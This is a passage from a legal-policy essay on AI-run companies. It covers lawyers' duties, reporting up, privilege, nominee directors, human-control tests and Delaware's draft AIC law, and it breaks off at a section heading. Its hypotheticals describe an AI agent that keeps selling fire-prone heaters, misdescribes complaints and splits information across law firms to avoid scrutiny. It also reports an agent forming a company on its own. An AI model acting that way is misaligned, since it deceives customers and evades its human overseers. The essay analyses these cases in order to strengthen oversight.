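The amount of inquiry depends on the risk. *Factual Inquiry in Accepting and Continuing Representations* (Ratnaswamy, 2024) lists the factors the ABA suggests, including whether the client is an entity, who its beneficial owners are and how well the lawyer knows it. A new AI-run company with an unidentified owner would look risky on all three. ABA Formal Opinion 513 calls for an inquiry that is neither "perfunctory" nor a "dragnet-style operation", according to a summary by the lawyer Thomas Spahn. The lawyer may go ahead despite some remaining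 doubt if the work is unlikely to further a crime or fraud. The opinion also warns about clients who pressure a lawyer to rush. An agent that answers every email within seconds may create this pressure even if the business is honest.

The amendment followed years of pressure from Congress and the Treasury, which wanted lawyers to do more against money laundering. One draft would have required lawyers to "investigate" their clients, but the ABA settled on "inquire", according to the Standing Committee on the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct (2024). Opponents, including the ABA's Business Law Section, worried about the cost, the loss of clients' trust and lawyers' exposure to discipline. In April 2024 the Colorado committee knew of no state that had adopted the change. The ABA described the duties as already implicit in its rules, but Stinson (2023) notes that the earlier Model Rules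 stated no affirmative duty to check a client's good faith outside litigation when there was no warning sign. An explicit duty matters for AI-run companies because a lawyer who doesn't ask questions may see only the information the agent selects.

If a lawyer has inquired and still does not know who is telling the truth, Opinion 491 lets her "credit an otherwise trustworthy client" (Holland & Knight, 2020). When the instructions come from an AI agent, she can look up published tests of the underlying model to help judge whether the agent is trustworthy. If those tests found that the model invented price histories to get discounts, she should ask for the supplier's own invoices.

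### A heater that catches fire

Suppose the online store sells a portable heater. The agent's returns file shows that 12 of the 3,000 heaters sold have caught fire, but the agent keeps selling them because the margin is high. It asks the store's outside lawyer to draft a reply assuring two angry customers that the heater is safe. She asks for the documents behind the complaints and receives the returns file. Federal law requires retailers to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission immediately about a defect that could create a substantial hazard, and the store has not done so.

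| Rule | When it applies | What the lawyer must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| Model Rule 1.2(d) | The lawyer knows that the client's conduct is criminal or fraudulent | Must not assist |
| Model Rule 1.13(b) | The lawyer knows of a violation, related to her work, that is likely to injure the company substantially | Must act in the company's interest, usually by reporting up |
| SEC Part 205 | A securities lawyer for a listed company becomes aware of credible evidence of a material violation | Must report up |
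| Model Rule 1.13(c) | The highest authority fails to address a clear violation that is reasonably certain to injure the company substantially | May tell outsiders |
| Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) | Disclosure is needed to prevent reasonably certain death or substantial bodily harm | May tell outsiders |
| Model Rule 1.16(a)(4), as amended | The client persists in using the lawyer's services for a crime or fraud | Must withdraw |

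The lawyer cannot write the letter, because it would help the store deceive its customers. She can explain the law to the agent and ask it to reconsider, which the North Carolina State Bar allows when someone has innocently misunderstood the law. The agent may reply at once that it has withdrawn the heater, but she should check the store's website and ask for proof that somebody has notified the commission.

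If the sales continue, she has to report up, which means taking the matter to a higher authority inside the company. But Rule 1.13(b) refers to misconduct by an "officer, employee or other person associated with the organization", which, read literally, doesn't include an AI agent. This reading would defeat the rule's purpose of protecting the company from those who act for it. It would also make little difference in practice, because the rule covers a refusal to act as well. If the lawyer tells a human who could stop the sales and that person does nothing, the rule applies to that person.

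Reporting up works best if the company has a board. Directors can switch the agent off, recall the heaters and notify the commission. They also have a personal reason to act, because Delaware courts let shareholders sue directors who consciously ignore such warnings.

If a listed company sells the heater, its securities lawyers also have to follow Part 205, rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2003 under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act (SEC, 2012). A lawyer must take evidence of a material violation to the chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive. If she doesn't get an appropriate response in reasonable time, she must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Part 205 suits AI-run companies better than Rule 1.13(b) because it requires only credible evidence that a violation is reasonably likely,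 and because it covers violations by the company itself, so it doesn't matter whether software counts as a person. It also lets the lawyer tell the SEC without the company's consent in order to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury.

Part 205 may still not cover the heater. At $60 each, the 3,000 heaters brought in $180,000, a trivial sum for the distributor with $2 billion in annual sales. The violation may not be material unless the fires could lead to large lawsuits or the company has misled investors about them. Only the SEC can enforce the rules, so a burned customer cannot sue a lawyer for breaking them.

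If the store has a human owner but no board, the owner is the highest authority. The lawyer should call him, because the agent may manage his email. Once she reports the violation, he can no longer honestly claim he didn't know about it, and that may matter more to him than her legal arguments. But he also profits from the heater, and limited liability may protect his other assets. If he replies that the agent handles such things, he has not addressed the violation.

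If no human has authority over the agent, the lawyer has nobody else to tell inside the company. Under Rule 1.13, other law determines who the highest authority is. If the law recognises the agent as that authority, she would be reporting the wrongdoing to the agent responsible for it, but she could report outside the company sooner, because the agent's refusal to stop would be the highest authority's failure to act. If the law doesn't recognise the agent, the company may have no highest authority, and it is then unclear whether the conditions of Rule 1.13(c) can ever be met.

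### Telling outsiders or withdrawing

Rule 1.13(c) lets lawyers disclose only what is needed to protect the company from injury, and it never requires disclosure. It also doesn't apply to a lawyer whom the company hired to investigate an alleged violation or to defend the company against a resulting claim. In North Carolina, the lawyer may disclose only what the state's general confidentiality rule permits.

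Model Rule 1.6(b)(1) protects customers more directly. If the store sells another 1,000 heaters and the rate of fires stays at 0.4 percent, the chance that at least one catches fire is

1 − 0.996^1000 ≈ 98 percent

A fire is therefore nearly certain, although each buyer faces a small risk. The ABA's comments treat later harm as reasonably certain if there is a present and substantial threat of it, and the risk of a heater catching fire in a bedroom seems to qualify. The Model Rules would then allow the lawyer to warn the commission but not require her to. TalksOnLaw's *Investigating the Client* notes that Florida's exceptions to confidentiality cover disclosures to prevent any crime by the client, as well as death or serious injury. Florida requires lawyers to make these disclosures.

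The lawyer can also withdraw, but she ordinarily still keeps the client's secrets. If a case is pending, she may need the court's permission. Under the ABA's comments, the court should ordinarily accept a statement that "professional considerations" require her to leave. The store's next lawyer may therefore learn nothing about the fires. A human manager might need weeks to replace a lawyer, while an agent could write to fifty firms in an afternoon and describe the problem differently to each.

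Rule 1.13(e) offers some protection. If the company dismisses the lawyer for reporting up, she must do what she reasonably believes necessary to make sure that its highest authority knows about the dismissal. The engagement letter can also protect her. The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 523* (2026) discusses agreements that let lawyers withdraw when the client substantially fails to meet an obligation regarding their services. The store's lawyer could make access to the agent's logs such an obligation. She would then have grounds to withdraw, after a reasonable warning, if the agent withheld the returns file.

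### Why a company needs a lawyer in court

AI-run companies need a lawyer to appear in federal court, but not for most other purposes. The usual authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993), although the question in that case was whether an association of prisoners could sue without paying court fees. The Court held that only natural persons could do so, and noted in its reasoning that for nearly two centuries corporations had been able to appear only through licensed counsel. It also observed that artificial entities cannot take oaths or go to prison for perjury, which is close to Hoel and Aguirre's worry about M-corps.

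The federal statute on representation lets parties conduct "their own cases personally or by counsel". The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho explains that a corporation, as an artificial entity, cannot conduct its own case. Courts apply the same rule to LLCs and enforce it strictly. When a company called Fabross appealed against the forfeiture of a house in Houston, Judge Murphy dismissed the appeal because a nonlawyer had signed the notice of appeal and the brief.

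A company whose agent drafts excellent pleadings still needs a lawyer to sign them. If it can't find one, it cannot sue, and it may lose by default if someone sues it. The lawyer also needs to know who can authorise a lawsuit, and Delaware's draft law has its own rule on this for AICs. An owner who runs the store in his own name, without a company, can represent himself and let an agent draft everything.

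A lawyer who signs a court filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made an inquiry "reasonable under the circumstances" into its facts and legal arguments, and that the filing has no improper purpose.

Suppose the agent wants to sue a supplier for $24,000, claiming that 400 heaters never arrived. It sends the lawyer an order, a proof of payment and a stock record. The lawyer can easily check the payment with the bank. But the agent wrote the stock record, so it adds little support to the agent's claim, and a careful lawyer would ask the delivery company for its records before filing. If the court's deadline is tomorrow, she can check less, because how much checking is reasonable depends partly on the time available.

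Courts have some discretion over how severely to enforce Rule 11. The other side must generally give the lawyer 21 days to withdraw or correct a filing before asking the court for sanctions. Sanctions may go no further than needed to deter repetition. Debt-collection suits and filings with false citations suggest that some lawyers are willing to risk them. The rule covers only what lawyers present to the court, so the store could sell dangerous heaters for years without anyone having to certify anything about them.

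### Legal opinions for lenders

A lender may require a legal opinion from the borrower's lawyer before it pays out a large loan. The lawyer is then making a statement to someone outside the company, who can often sue her if she was careless.

Such opinions commonly state that the borrower has "duly authorised" the loan agreement. This means that the people who had to approve it under company law and the company's own documents did so in the required way. It does not mean that the loan is wise or that the borrower is honest or able to repay it. The lawyer would read the store's certificate of formation and operating agreement, find out who must approve borrowing and check that they did.

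If the operating agreement gives the agent the power to approve a loan, the company's lawyer has to decide whether software can validly do so. Delaware's LLC law defines a manager as a person, and scholars disagree about whether an agent can fill the role. Before giving an unqualified opinion, a cautious lawyer would ask the owner to approve the loan in writing, so that her opinion doesn't depend on the agent's authority. A company without a human owner can't do this, and may be unable to get the opinion or the loan.

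Lawyers usually rely on a company officer's certificate for some of the facts behind an opinion, such as whether anyone has amended the operating agreement. *Ethics Issues in Opinion Practice* explains that reports by the ABA and state bars help define the care that lawyers owe in this work. Customary practice allows lawyers to rely on a certificate for facts unless they know it is wrong or the circumstances make reliance unreasonable. They may not rely on one that merely states the legal conclusion, such as "the company has duly authorised the loan", because the lender is paying for the lawyer's judgement on that point.

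The store's agent could accurately certify when it received the lender's documents, and logs from the agent's vendor could confirm the date. It could not reliably certify whether the owner has made side agreements, since he may not have told it about them. After seeing the agent misdescribe the heater complaints, the lawyer should ask for independent evidence of any fact that matters to the opinion.

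### Privilege for exchanges with AI

If the lawyer discusses the heater with the agent, a court might later order the store to hand over the messages. Attorney-client privilege normally protects confidential communications between client and lawyer made for legal advice. A separate rule protects "work product", or material prepared for litigation. Several American courts ruled in 2026 on how these protections apply to AI systems, but the reported cases involved human users, and none of the rulings concerned an agent that managed the client.

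Judge Rakoff (2026) made the strictest ruling, in *United States v. Heppner*. Prosecutors had charged Bradley Heppner, a company executive, with crimes including securities fraud and false statements to auditors. After he learned he was a target, he used Anthropic's Claude to prepare 31 documents about his possible defence. Rakoff ruled that the documents were not protected, because Claude is not a lawyer, its privacy policy let Anthropic collect and disclose what users wrote, and Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it. He added that privilege requires "a trusting human relationship". He left open whether Claude could count as the lawyer's agent if the lawyer had directed its use.

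Other judges have given more protection to work product. On 10 February 2026, the day Rakoff announced his decision in court, a federal court in Michigan refused to make a self-represented woman hand over her AI materials in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, according to Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools*. The court reasoned that ChatGPT and similar programs "are tools, not persons", so using them does not disclose anything to an opponent. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable?* counts at least eight rulings in about four months, most of them more protective than *Heppner*. No appeal court had reviewed any of them.

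Neither approach fits an AI-run company well. Under *Heppner*, sharing a lawyer's advice with an AI system can waive the privilege, so a lawyer who sends advice to the AI agent managing the company might waive it. Under *Warner*, writing to the agent might be like using an email program, which would preserve the protection but also suggests that the agent cannot instruct a lawyer. The vendor's contract will probably matter. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a federal court in Colorado allowed the use of AI on confidential documents only if the provider may not train on or disclose them and must delete them on request.

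If privilege is doubtful, investigators have a better chance of reading what the agent told the lawyer about the fires. Owners may respond by keeping legal matters away from the agent and speaking to the lawyer themselves. This could be useful, because a human would then know about the problem.

Lawsuits cause another difficulty, because the company may receive the other side's secrets. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, a court order required each party to certify several safeguards before submitting confidential files to an AI tool. Alan Tillman, who was representing himself, gave an AI agent access to Airbnb's files on his own computer and argued that he had uploaded nothing. On 2 December 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Kansas ruled that giving the agent access counted as submitting the files, and barred him from using AI on them (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access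 was submission*). Under a similar order, an AI agent managing a company could not read confidential evidence against the company, so the outside lawyer and the owner, if there is one, would have to run the case.

### Confidentiality and loyalty

Lawyers have some advantages over auditors as a check on AI-run companies. They may learn of a plan before the agent carries it out, and their work covers safety, competition and employment law, most of which an audit barely touches. The company also needs them in court. A lawyer's warning can also make it dangerous for a distant owner to do nothing, because he then knows about the problem.

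However, lawyers owe their duties mainly to the client. An auditor's report is meant for outsiders, while a lawyer's advice is confidential, and most exceptions permit disclosure without requiring it. The lawyer also depends on the client for fees and often for information. Gilson's point about clients who can easily change lawyers applies strongly to a company whose agent can replace its lawyer in a day. The agent could also divide the work so that one firm sees the customer complaints, another sees the supplier contract, and neither sees the returns file.

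Companies can also misuse confidentiality. In September 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Meta to recheck its privilege claims on 300 documents after opposing lawyers alleged a "culture of privilege abuse", according to Law360's *Meta Celebrates 'Abuse' Of Atty-Client Privilege, Judge Told*. The order does not prove the allegation. An agent could copy a lawyer into every message about a defective product with almost no effort, and opponents would then have to contest thousands of privilege claims.

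The number of clients a lawyer has may matter as much as the rules. ZwillGen's *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026) warns that one human adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 accounts managed by AI. The essay concerns AI that replaces professionals, but a lawyer who serves AI-run companies through a single platform could have as many clients. If she worked 2,000 hours a year, she would have 12 minutes a year for each client, hardly enough to read the returns file, let alone follow up on it.

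Confidentiality is usually defended on the grounds that clients tell lawyers the truth only if it is safe to do so, and that lawyers who know the truth can talk them out of breaking the law. This argument is weaker for an AI agent, because its answers depend on its training and instructions rather than a fear of prison. It still applies to the owners, who decide whether the lawyer may see the agent's logs. Requiring lawyers to report dangerous products would therefore probably reduce candour less at an AI-run company than at an ordinary one, though some owners would show the lawyer less.

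England goes somewhat further. Solicitors must keep clients' affairs confidential and take instructions only from the client or someone properly authorised. But when their professional principles conflict, those that protect the wider public interest come before the client's interests. In some kinds of work, including company formation and the sale of businesses, they must also report suspected money laundering to the National Crime Agency, and may commit an offence if they tip off the client. If knowingly selling the heater is a crime, the profits are proceeds of crime, and a solicitor handling the sale of the store might have to report them. A solicitor who learned of the fires while advising on the customers' complaints would usually not have to report them, because legal privilege would cover what the client told her.

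## Forming an AI-run company and paying a human to sign

An English solicitor who sets up a company must check who the client is. In most of the United States, people can form a company by filling in a short form and paying a fee, without a lawyer, an accountant or a notary. In May 2026 a software project called ClawBank announced that its AI agent had formed a company this way by itself.

### Manfred's company in Ohio

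ClawBank provides banking and other financial services for AI agents. On 1 May 2026 it announced on X that an agent named Manfred had registered Aineko LLC in Ohio without direct instruction, JBizNews reports. Redwerk's *Responsibility Gap* quotes a post from the agent's account: "I do not need permission to exist. I am the precedent."

*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a post by BlockEden.xyz, which sells services to crypto developers, gives the most detailed account. It says Manfred applied online to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) for an Employer Identification Number (EIN), the federal tax number for businesses, and received it within seconds. Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account in the company's name and set up a crypto wallet. According to the post, no human signed the founding documents.

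The table compares these claims with the people whom each step normally requires.

| Step | What Manfred reportedly did | Who normally has to be named |
|---|---|---|
| State filing | Registered Aineko LLC in Ohio | A signer, and a person or company in Ohio that agrees to receive legal papers |
| Tax number | Filled in IRS Form SS-4 | A "responsible party", who must be a human with a taxpayer number |
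| Bank account | Opened an account in the company's name | Every human who owns at least 25 percent, and one human with significant control |
| Crypto wallet | Set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies | Nobody, if the user holds the keys; an exchange or bank linked to it usually checks its customer |

Nearly all of this information comes from ClawBank and its developer, Justice Conder. Griffin (2026), in *ClawBank AI Manfred forms its own US corporation and gets bank account*, quotes Conder as saying that "to the company's knowledge" no AI agent had done this before. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* treats the whole event as the developer's claim.

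The order of events is also unclear. JBizNews reports that Manfred said in a manifesto published in April, before Aineko LLC existed, that it already had a bank account. That account can't have belonged to the LLC, so it was probably in the name of a person or another company.

The tax number, or EIN, raises a bigger problem. The application, Form SS-4, must name the individual who ultimately controls the company, and it is signed under penalty of perjury. BlockEden.xyz points out that either ClawBank named Conder or another person as the responsible party, in which case Manfred does not control the company on paper, or the form was inaccurate. The EIN was issued within seconds, which suggests that the IRS's computers matched a name to a taxpayer number and that no official asked who really ran the business.

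Rentier Digital's *An AI Just Got a Bank Account* says Conder signed as "legal guarantor" for the LLC, but gives no source. An LLC doesn't need a guarantor to exist. A guarantor promises to pay somebody else's debts. Banks often ask this of a small company's owner, so Conder may have given the bank a guarantee. The article also says both that Conder filled in a form and that Manfred did everything by itself.

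The bank should have made the most thorough check, because federal rules require banks to identify the people behind a company before opening an account. It is unclear from these reports which bank was involved or whose documents it accepted.

Reports about Meow, a rival service, suggest what probably happened. *Form Your LLC in Claude* (Crawford, 2026) describes forming a Delaware LLC and opening a bank account in one conversation with an AI model. Crawford answered the agent's questions, and the agent did the paperwork. In Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), a start-up investor reports that an agent opened an account from a single prompt, except that a human had to approve the verification documents. Manfred most likely filled in the forms while a person provided the identity. This is still a real change because the agent did work that people used to pay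 a formation service to do.

According to Redwerk, ClawBank customers can now order an LLC or a corporation with its tax number, and an agent can run the company from the first day. If Aineko LLC has a single human owner, its 2026 profits normally belong on that person's tax return, due in 2027. The owner would then have to sign a return that includes whatever Manfred earned by trading.

### Companies that need a human director

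Manfred would have needed a human director to form a Delaware corporation, because every director there must be a natural person. The United Kingdom requires a company to have at least one human director, who must agree to serve, but its other directors can be companies.

An AI agent can run a company that has a human director. In litigation over the 1995 collapse of Barings Bank, an English court held that directors may delegate their work but must continue to supervise the people who do it. By analogy, the director of a British online store could let an agent set prices and pay suppliers but would have to keep checking what it did, and a court can disqualify a director who never checks.

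In Germany, founders of a limited company must go to a notary, a trained lawyer who holds a public office. The notary checks who they are, explains the deed and must refuse to take part if the company clearly has an unlawful purpose. The managing director must be a human. An American notary public mostly checks a signer's identity and witnesses the signature, and most states don't require one to form a company. The German notary is involved only when the company is formed and when it makes certain later changes, such as amending its articles, so the managing director could form the company and hand the business to an AI agent a week later without telling the notary.

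American LLCs have no board, so the rule about human directors doesn't apply to them. Their owners, called members, can be other companies, and in many states the public filing doesn't name them.

### An LLC without members

Bayern argues that an LLC could have no members. A person would form an LLC and sign an operating agreement that commits the company to follow an algorithm's decisions. The founder would then transfer money to the company and resign as its only member. Under the uniform act on which many states based their LLC laws, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern reads this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override, in which case the company could continue indefinitely without members.

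Critics such as the lawyer Matthew Scherer doubt that courts would accept Bayern's reading. An operating agreement is a contract among members, and it is odd for a contract to govern a company after every party to it has left. The legislators who wrote these statutes were trying to give human owners flexibility and probably never considered a company without human owners. The reading is even harder to defend in Delaware, where an LLC generally dissolves after its last member leaves unless someone becomes a member in time. Courts do not appear to have settled the question.

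A founder could also set up two LLCs that own each other and then withdraw from both. Each would still have a member, the other LLC, but tracing the ownership would never lead to a person. *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes dealing with such structures by tracing the chain of control behind a company or machine and treating the entity as dormant if the chain does not end in an accountable human. This would work only if banks and registries adopted the model, and they would still have to find out whether the human at the end of the chain controlled anything.

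Several jurisdictions, including Wyoming and the Marshall Islands, have created legal forms for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly on software and their members' votes. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that where the law treats corporations and other non-human entities as persons, responsibility still traces back to identifiable humans. An organisation without a human signer is still subject to the law. In 2023, according to BlockEden.xyz, an American commodities regulator won a judgment against Ooki DAO after the court treated it as a "person" that could be liable. Ooki DAO never appeared in court, although several outside groups filed briefs opposing the regulator's position.

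Rhee, in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, sees no inherent conflict between legal personhood and a machine, so a legislature could allow an AI to be a director, member or manager in its own right. Markovic reports that at least four American states prohibit AI personhood. These bans hardly affect AI-run companies, because the company is the legal person and the software only runs it. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would prohibit AI personhood and also bar AI systems from serving as company managers. If it became law, Aineko LLC would need a human manager, at least on paper.

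### Who checks the people behind a company

American states generally require a company to have a registered agent, a person or firm that receives court papers and official letters for it. Registered agents don't investigate or vouch for the companies they represent. The New York Times reported in 2012 that one office in Wilmington, Delaware, was the legal address of about 285,000 businesses.

The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury. The Treasury expected more than 32 million companies to report. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States and kept the requirement only for foreign companies registered to do business there. An Ohio LLC formed in 2026 therefore did not have to report its owners, although BlockEden.xyz lists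 the Act among Manfred's legal problems.

The United Kingdom, by contrast, has required new company directors to verify their identity since 18 November 2025. Existing directors had about a year to do so. People who own more than a quarter of a company must also verify their identity. They can do this through a government website or an authorised provider, such as an accountant, solicitor or formation agent supervised under anti-money-laundering rules. This stops people from registering invented directors or using a stranger's name. However, a real person who lends her name to a company for a fee will pass the check with her own passport.

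The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Under these standards, lawyers, notaries, accountants and company-service providers must identify their clients and the real owners when they form or manage companies. The standards also cover people who serve as directors for others as a business, or who arrange for someone else to do so. The United States has not generally applied these duties to lawyers, accountants or formation agents. An American bank is therefore often the first to ask who is behind a new company, and a company that uses only cryptocurrency may avoid even that check.

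According to Markovic, Hoel and Aguirre suggest that updated FATF standards could help control M-corps, their term for companies with no human in charge, by cutting them off from the banking system. A bank can refuse an account much more quickly than a court can dissolve a company. But the bank would have to tell whether the human who passed the identity check actually controls the company.

### The directors of Sark

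A stand-in is a person paid to hold a legal post or sign papers without real control of the company. Lawyers usually call a stand-in who serves as a director a nominee director. Some nominees do honest work. Singapore and Australia require companies to have a resident director, so foreign owners often pay somebody local to fill the post and watch over the business.

Sark, a small island in the English Channel, became known for residents who served as nominee directors of British companies for a fee. The companies could gain tax advantages if their directors lived and met outside the United Kingdom. A 1998 review for the British government estimated that the island's roughly 575 residents held about 15,000 directorships.

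The best-known court case is *Official Receiver v Vass* (1999). The defendant had been a director of at least 1,313 British companies. Working 2,000 hours a year, he would have had about an hour and a half a year for each. An English court found him unfit because he had taken the posts without supervising the companies, and it disqualified him for seven years. Anyone who acts as a director while disqualified commits a crime and can become personally liable for the company's debts.

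The penalty did not end the trade. In 2012 the Guardian and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who together had fronted for more than 21,500 companies. One of them, Sarah Petre-Mears, had moved from Sark to the Caribbean island of Nevis and held more than 1,200 directorships. The journalists also reported that the real owners kept control by having the nominee sign a general power of attorney, which let the owner run everything, and often an undated letter of resignation, which the owner could use at any time.

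An AI-run company could use the same documents. The human director would sign a power of attorney to the owner, who would give the agent the passwords. This might take less of the director's time, because the agent could draft the minutes and annual filings and send them for signature in batches. Eight people could front for 10,000 M-corps if each took on 1,313 companies.

### Testing whether the human has control

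Hoel and Aguirre would require every company, including foreign companies that operate in the jurisdiction, to have an identifiable human with real control. They also propose a national registry that gives each AI agent an identifier, like a licence plate, linking it to a human supervisor. They have not worked out how far a jurisdiction could restrict companies formed elsewhere, or what to do about paid stand-ins.

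Hoel and Aguirre's rule has support from people who otherwise disagree with them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have argued that giving AI some rights could make humans safer, but they and their co-author Arbel would also require an A-corp to have identifiable human owners. Those owners mainly have to be traceable, while Hoel and Aguirre would require a human with real control, which is much harder to verify.

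Under McKee's (2026) definition in *Who Can Say No?*, an organisation controls its AI only if someone there can detect serious problems, challenge decisions, stop the system and undo the results, and stands to lose something by failing to act. McKee is writing about the companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the definition also works for a small shop.

Suppose the online store's owner moves abroad and pays a neighbour $500 a year to be the store's responsible human. To detect a problem, the neighbour needs to see the agent's logs and get bank statements directly from the bank. She can challenge a decision only if she understands the business well enough to notice that the decision is strange. To stop the agent, she must be able to block payments and switch it off without the owner's permission. To reverse a decision, she may need money to cancel an order or recall a product. If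 she has none of these powers, she is a stand-in, even if she is honest.

McKee also asks for a stop that someone has used or tested. A bank or regulator could check this at the store with little effort. The neighbour would block the agent's payments for an hour, and the bank would confirm that none had gone out. The stop would still be ineffective if a power of attorney let the owner overrule the neighbour, so the law would have to void such agreements or require their disclosure. FATF already asks countries to license nominees or make them disclose whom they act for. An owner could still make a secret agreement, but if the law made it void, the neighbour could break it without legal consequences.

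Hoel and Aguirre's registry would also show the number of agents linked to each supervisor. A bank that saw 1,313 companies next to one name would not need to test whether that person controlled any of them.

### Whether the responsible human should have a licence

A government could require the responsible human to be a licensed accountant or lawyer. This would help most with the last part of McKee's definition, because a professional can lose the right to practise as well as the fee. Professional bodies already know who their members are and can discipline them without a criminal trial. An accountant is also better than most people at noticing when a store's sales don't match its bank deposits.

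However, whether an accountant or lawyer can stop an agent depends on the passwords, the bank mandate and the company's constitution, not on their licence. Few of them can tell from a log why a model made a decision, and a software engineer might detect some problems sooner. The role also conflicts with their other work. An accountant who is responsible for the store's conduct cannot independently audit its accounts. A lawyer in that position would be advising on her own decisions, which can put the legal privilege for that advice at risk. Professional insurance also often excludes claims about work as a director.

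In *Public Prosecutor v Zheng Jia* (2022), Singapore's High Court dealt with a chartered accountant who set up companies for foreign clients and supplied another man as their local nominee director. The courts convicted the accountant of helping that man neglect his duties as a director. Since June 2025, Singapore has required anyone who serves as a nominee director as a business to be appointed through a registered company-service provider, which must judge whether the person is fit for the post.

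The obvious person to sign for the online store is its owner, who has money at stake, can change the agent's instructions and costs nothing extra. A paid professional matters more for companies whose owners live abroad, want to stay hidden or don't exist. Some of these companies are legitimate, but many are probably the kind that Hoel and Aguirre worry about, which have reason to look for a signer who asks few questions.

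Price competition would help them find one. If a careful professional spends 40 hours a year on each company and charges $150 an hour, the fee is $6,000. Companies like Andon Labs' online businesses, which had made almost no sales, could not pay it. Somebody who signs without looking can charge far less, and the threat of losing a licence deters this person less with every company added. Suppose an accountant near retirement could still earn $1 million from other licensed work, and each company has a 0.5 percent chance per year of a scandal that would cost the licence. If the scandals are independent, the expected loss per company for a signer with N companies is

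$1,000,000 × (1 − 0.995^N) ÷ N

The accountant's expected loss from losing the licence is $5,000 a year when signing for one company, but only about $990 per company when signing for 1,000, because the licence can be lost only once. At $1,500 per company, the accountant would take in $1.5 million in the first year and still make a profit, even though a scandal that year is almost certain. The signers who charge the least would tend to be those with the least left to earn from their licences.

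Limiting how many companies one person can sign for would prevent much of this. A 1999 law introduced Ireland's limit of 25 directorships per person, which has some exceptions. In the example above, a limit of 25 would keep the expected loss at about $4,700 per company, close to the figure for a signer with only one company. The signer would also have to charge more to make a living from 25 clients, so careful competitors would be at less of a price disadvantage.

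Alternatively, the law could require signers to deposit $5,000 for each company and forfeit it after a serious failure to supervise. Someone who signed for 1,000 companies would then have $5 million at stake instead of one licence. This would also work for unlicensed people, such as a software engineer who understands the agent well. But if the company's owner secretly provides the deposit, the signer again has little to lose.

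Both measures depend on someone counting each signer's companies. Companies House, the British register, can find every British company that has a given director, but not companies registered in Ohio or the Marshall Islands. A signer who reached the limit in one country could take on another 25 companies in a second country.

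## Two draft laws for AI-run companies: Delaware and Argentina

Delaware's draft law for AI-run companies would protect outsiders mainly by requiring the owner to keep enough money in the company. It would not require an accountant or lawyer to certify anything. In Argentina, legislators have two competing bills, and the main dispute is over who is responsible for what the software does.

The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), dated 2 June, would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. AICs could operate only in a regulatory sandbox, a programme in which the state supervises companies that try something new and excuses them from some rules. The sandbox would last 30 months, and each company's test could last up to 24 months. On 19 November 2026 Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the draft in the legislature, and her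 article still linked to the June version. Legislators will probably take it up in 2027, according to Spotlight Delaware. It would need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a tax.

### The owner, the agent and what they sign

An AIC has a single owner, called the member, and an AI agent as its manager. The draft allows a human manager only for short gaps between agents. If the AIC loses its agent, the member runs the business and has 30 days to appoint a new one. If the member doesn't, a court can dissolve the company. A member who stops trusting AI agents would have to close the AIC or move the business to an ordinary company.

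The company-law part of the draft lets an individual be the member, but the sandbox admits only entities formed in Delaware and doesn't count individuals as entities. The owner of the online store would have to set up a Delaware LLC, which would apply to the sandbox and become the AIC's member. The LLC must name a human contact and a human representative. Neither needs any control over the agent, so both could be stand-ins.

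The draft also allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity. Read literally, this would let an AIC sell heaters to shops organised as companies but not to ordinary customers. The drafters may not have intended this, since other provisions deal with consumer protection. To be safe, suppose the store's owner uses the AIC to sell heaters wholesale.

Section 81-301 requires the agent to document every action it takes in a signed record. The member must keep the business's records for at least two years after the test ends, and the sandbox rules count everything the agent receives or produces as a record. This would give an auditor much better material than the agent's own summary of the year. However, the agent's signature shows only which software made the record, and nobody is required to read the record. If the agent doesn't keep this record, the state can close the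 AIC. But the member may not have to pay anything, because a failure to observe formalities is not by itself a reason to make the member liable for the AIC's debts.

The member signs the documents that the AIC files with the state and affirms under penalty of perjury that they are accurate, but these documents contain very little. The certificate of formation gives the names of the company, its member and its registered agent, the relevant addresses, the company's purpose, and a statement that an AI agent manages it. It may not include anything else, and the draft does not require AICs to file accounts. Applicants must separately prove to the state that they have enough capital, but this proof is not among the things they must swear to.

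Someone who loses money by relying on a false filing can claim damages from the signer, the member or the AIC, but only from those who knew of the error at the time of filing. An owner who signs what the agent drafted without asking questions is fairly safe from this claim. The AIC is less safe because section 81-103 presumes that the agent and the company, but not the member, know every fact that the agent has or could work out.

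The same section would presume that an agent intended its actions and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. If the agent invented a customer, for example, Delaware law would presume that it meant to. This would give courts a rule on intent that they now lack, but an auditor would still have to apply ISA 240, which defines fraud as an act by individuals.

Under the draft, "an agent" may also sign a filing for the member if the filing affirms that the agent has authority. The agent would normally be a lawyer or a formation service. But the provision does not clearly exclude the AI agent, which penalties for perjury would not deter, and other parts of the draft treat software as able to sign records.

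The rules on lawsuits are stricter. Under section 81-702 of the June text, only the member may start a lawsuit to enforce the AIC's rights. A lawyer told by the agent to sue would therefore need to hear from somebody who can speak for the member LLC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, however, wrote in July that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction", and the draft's main author, the corporate lawyer John Mark Zeberkiewicz, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits.

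### Who decides which companies get in

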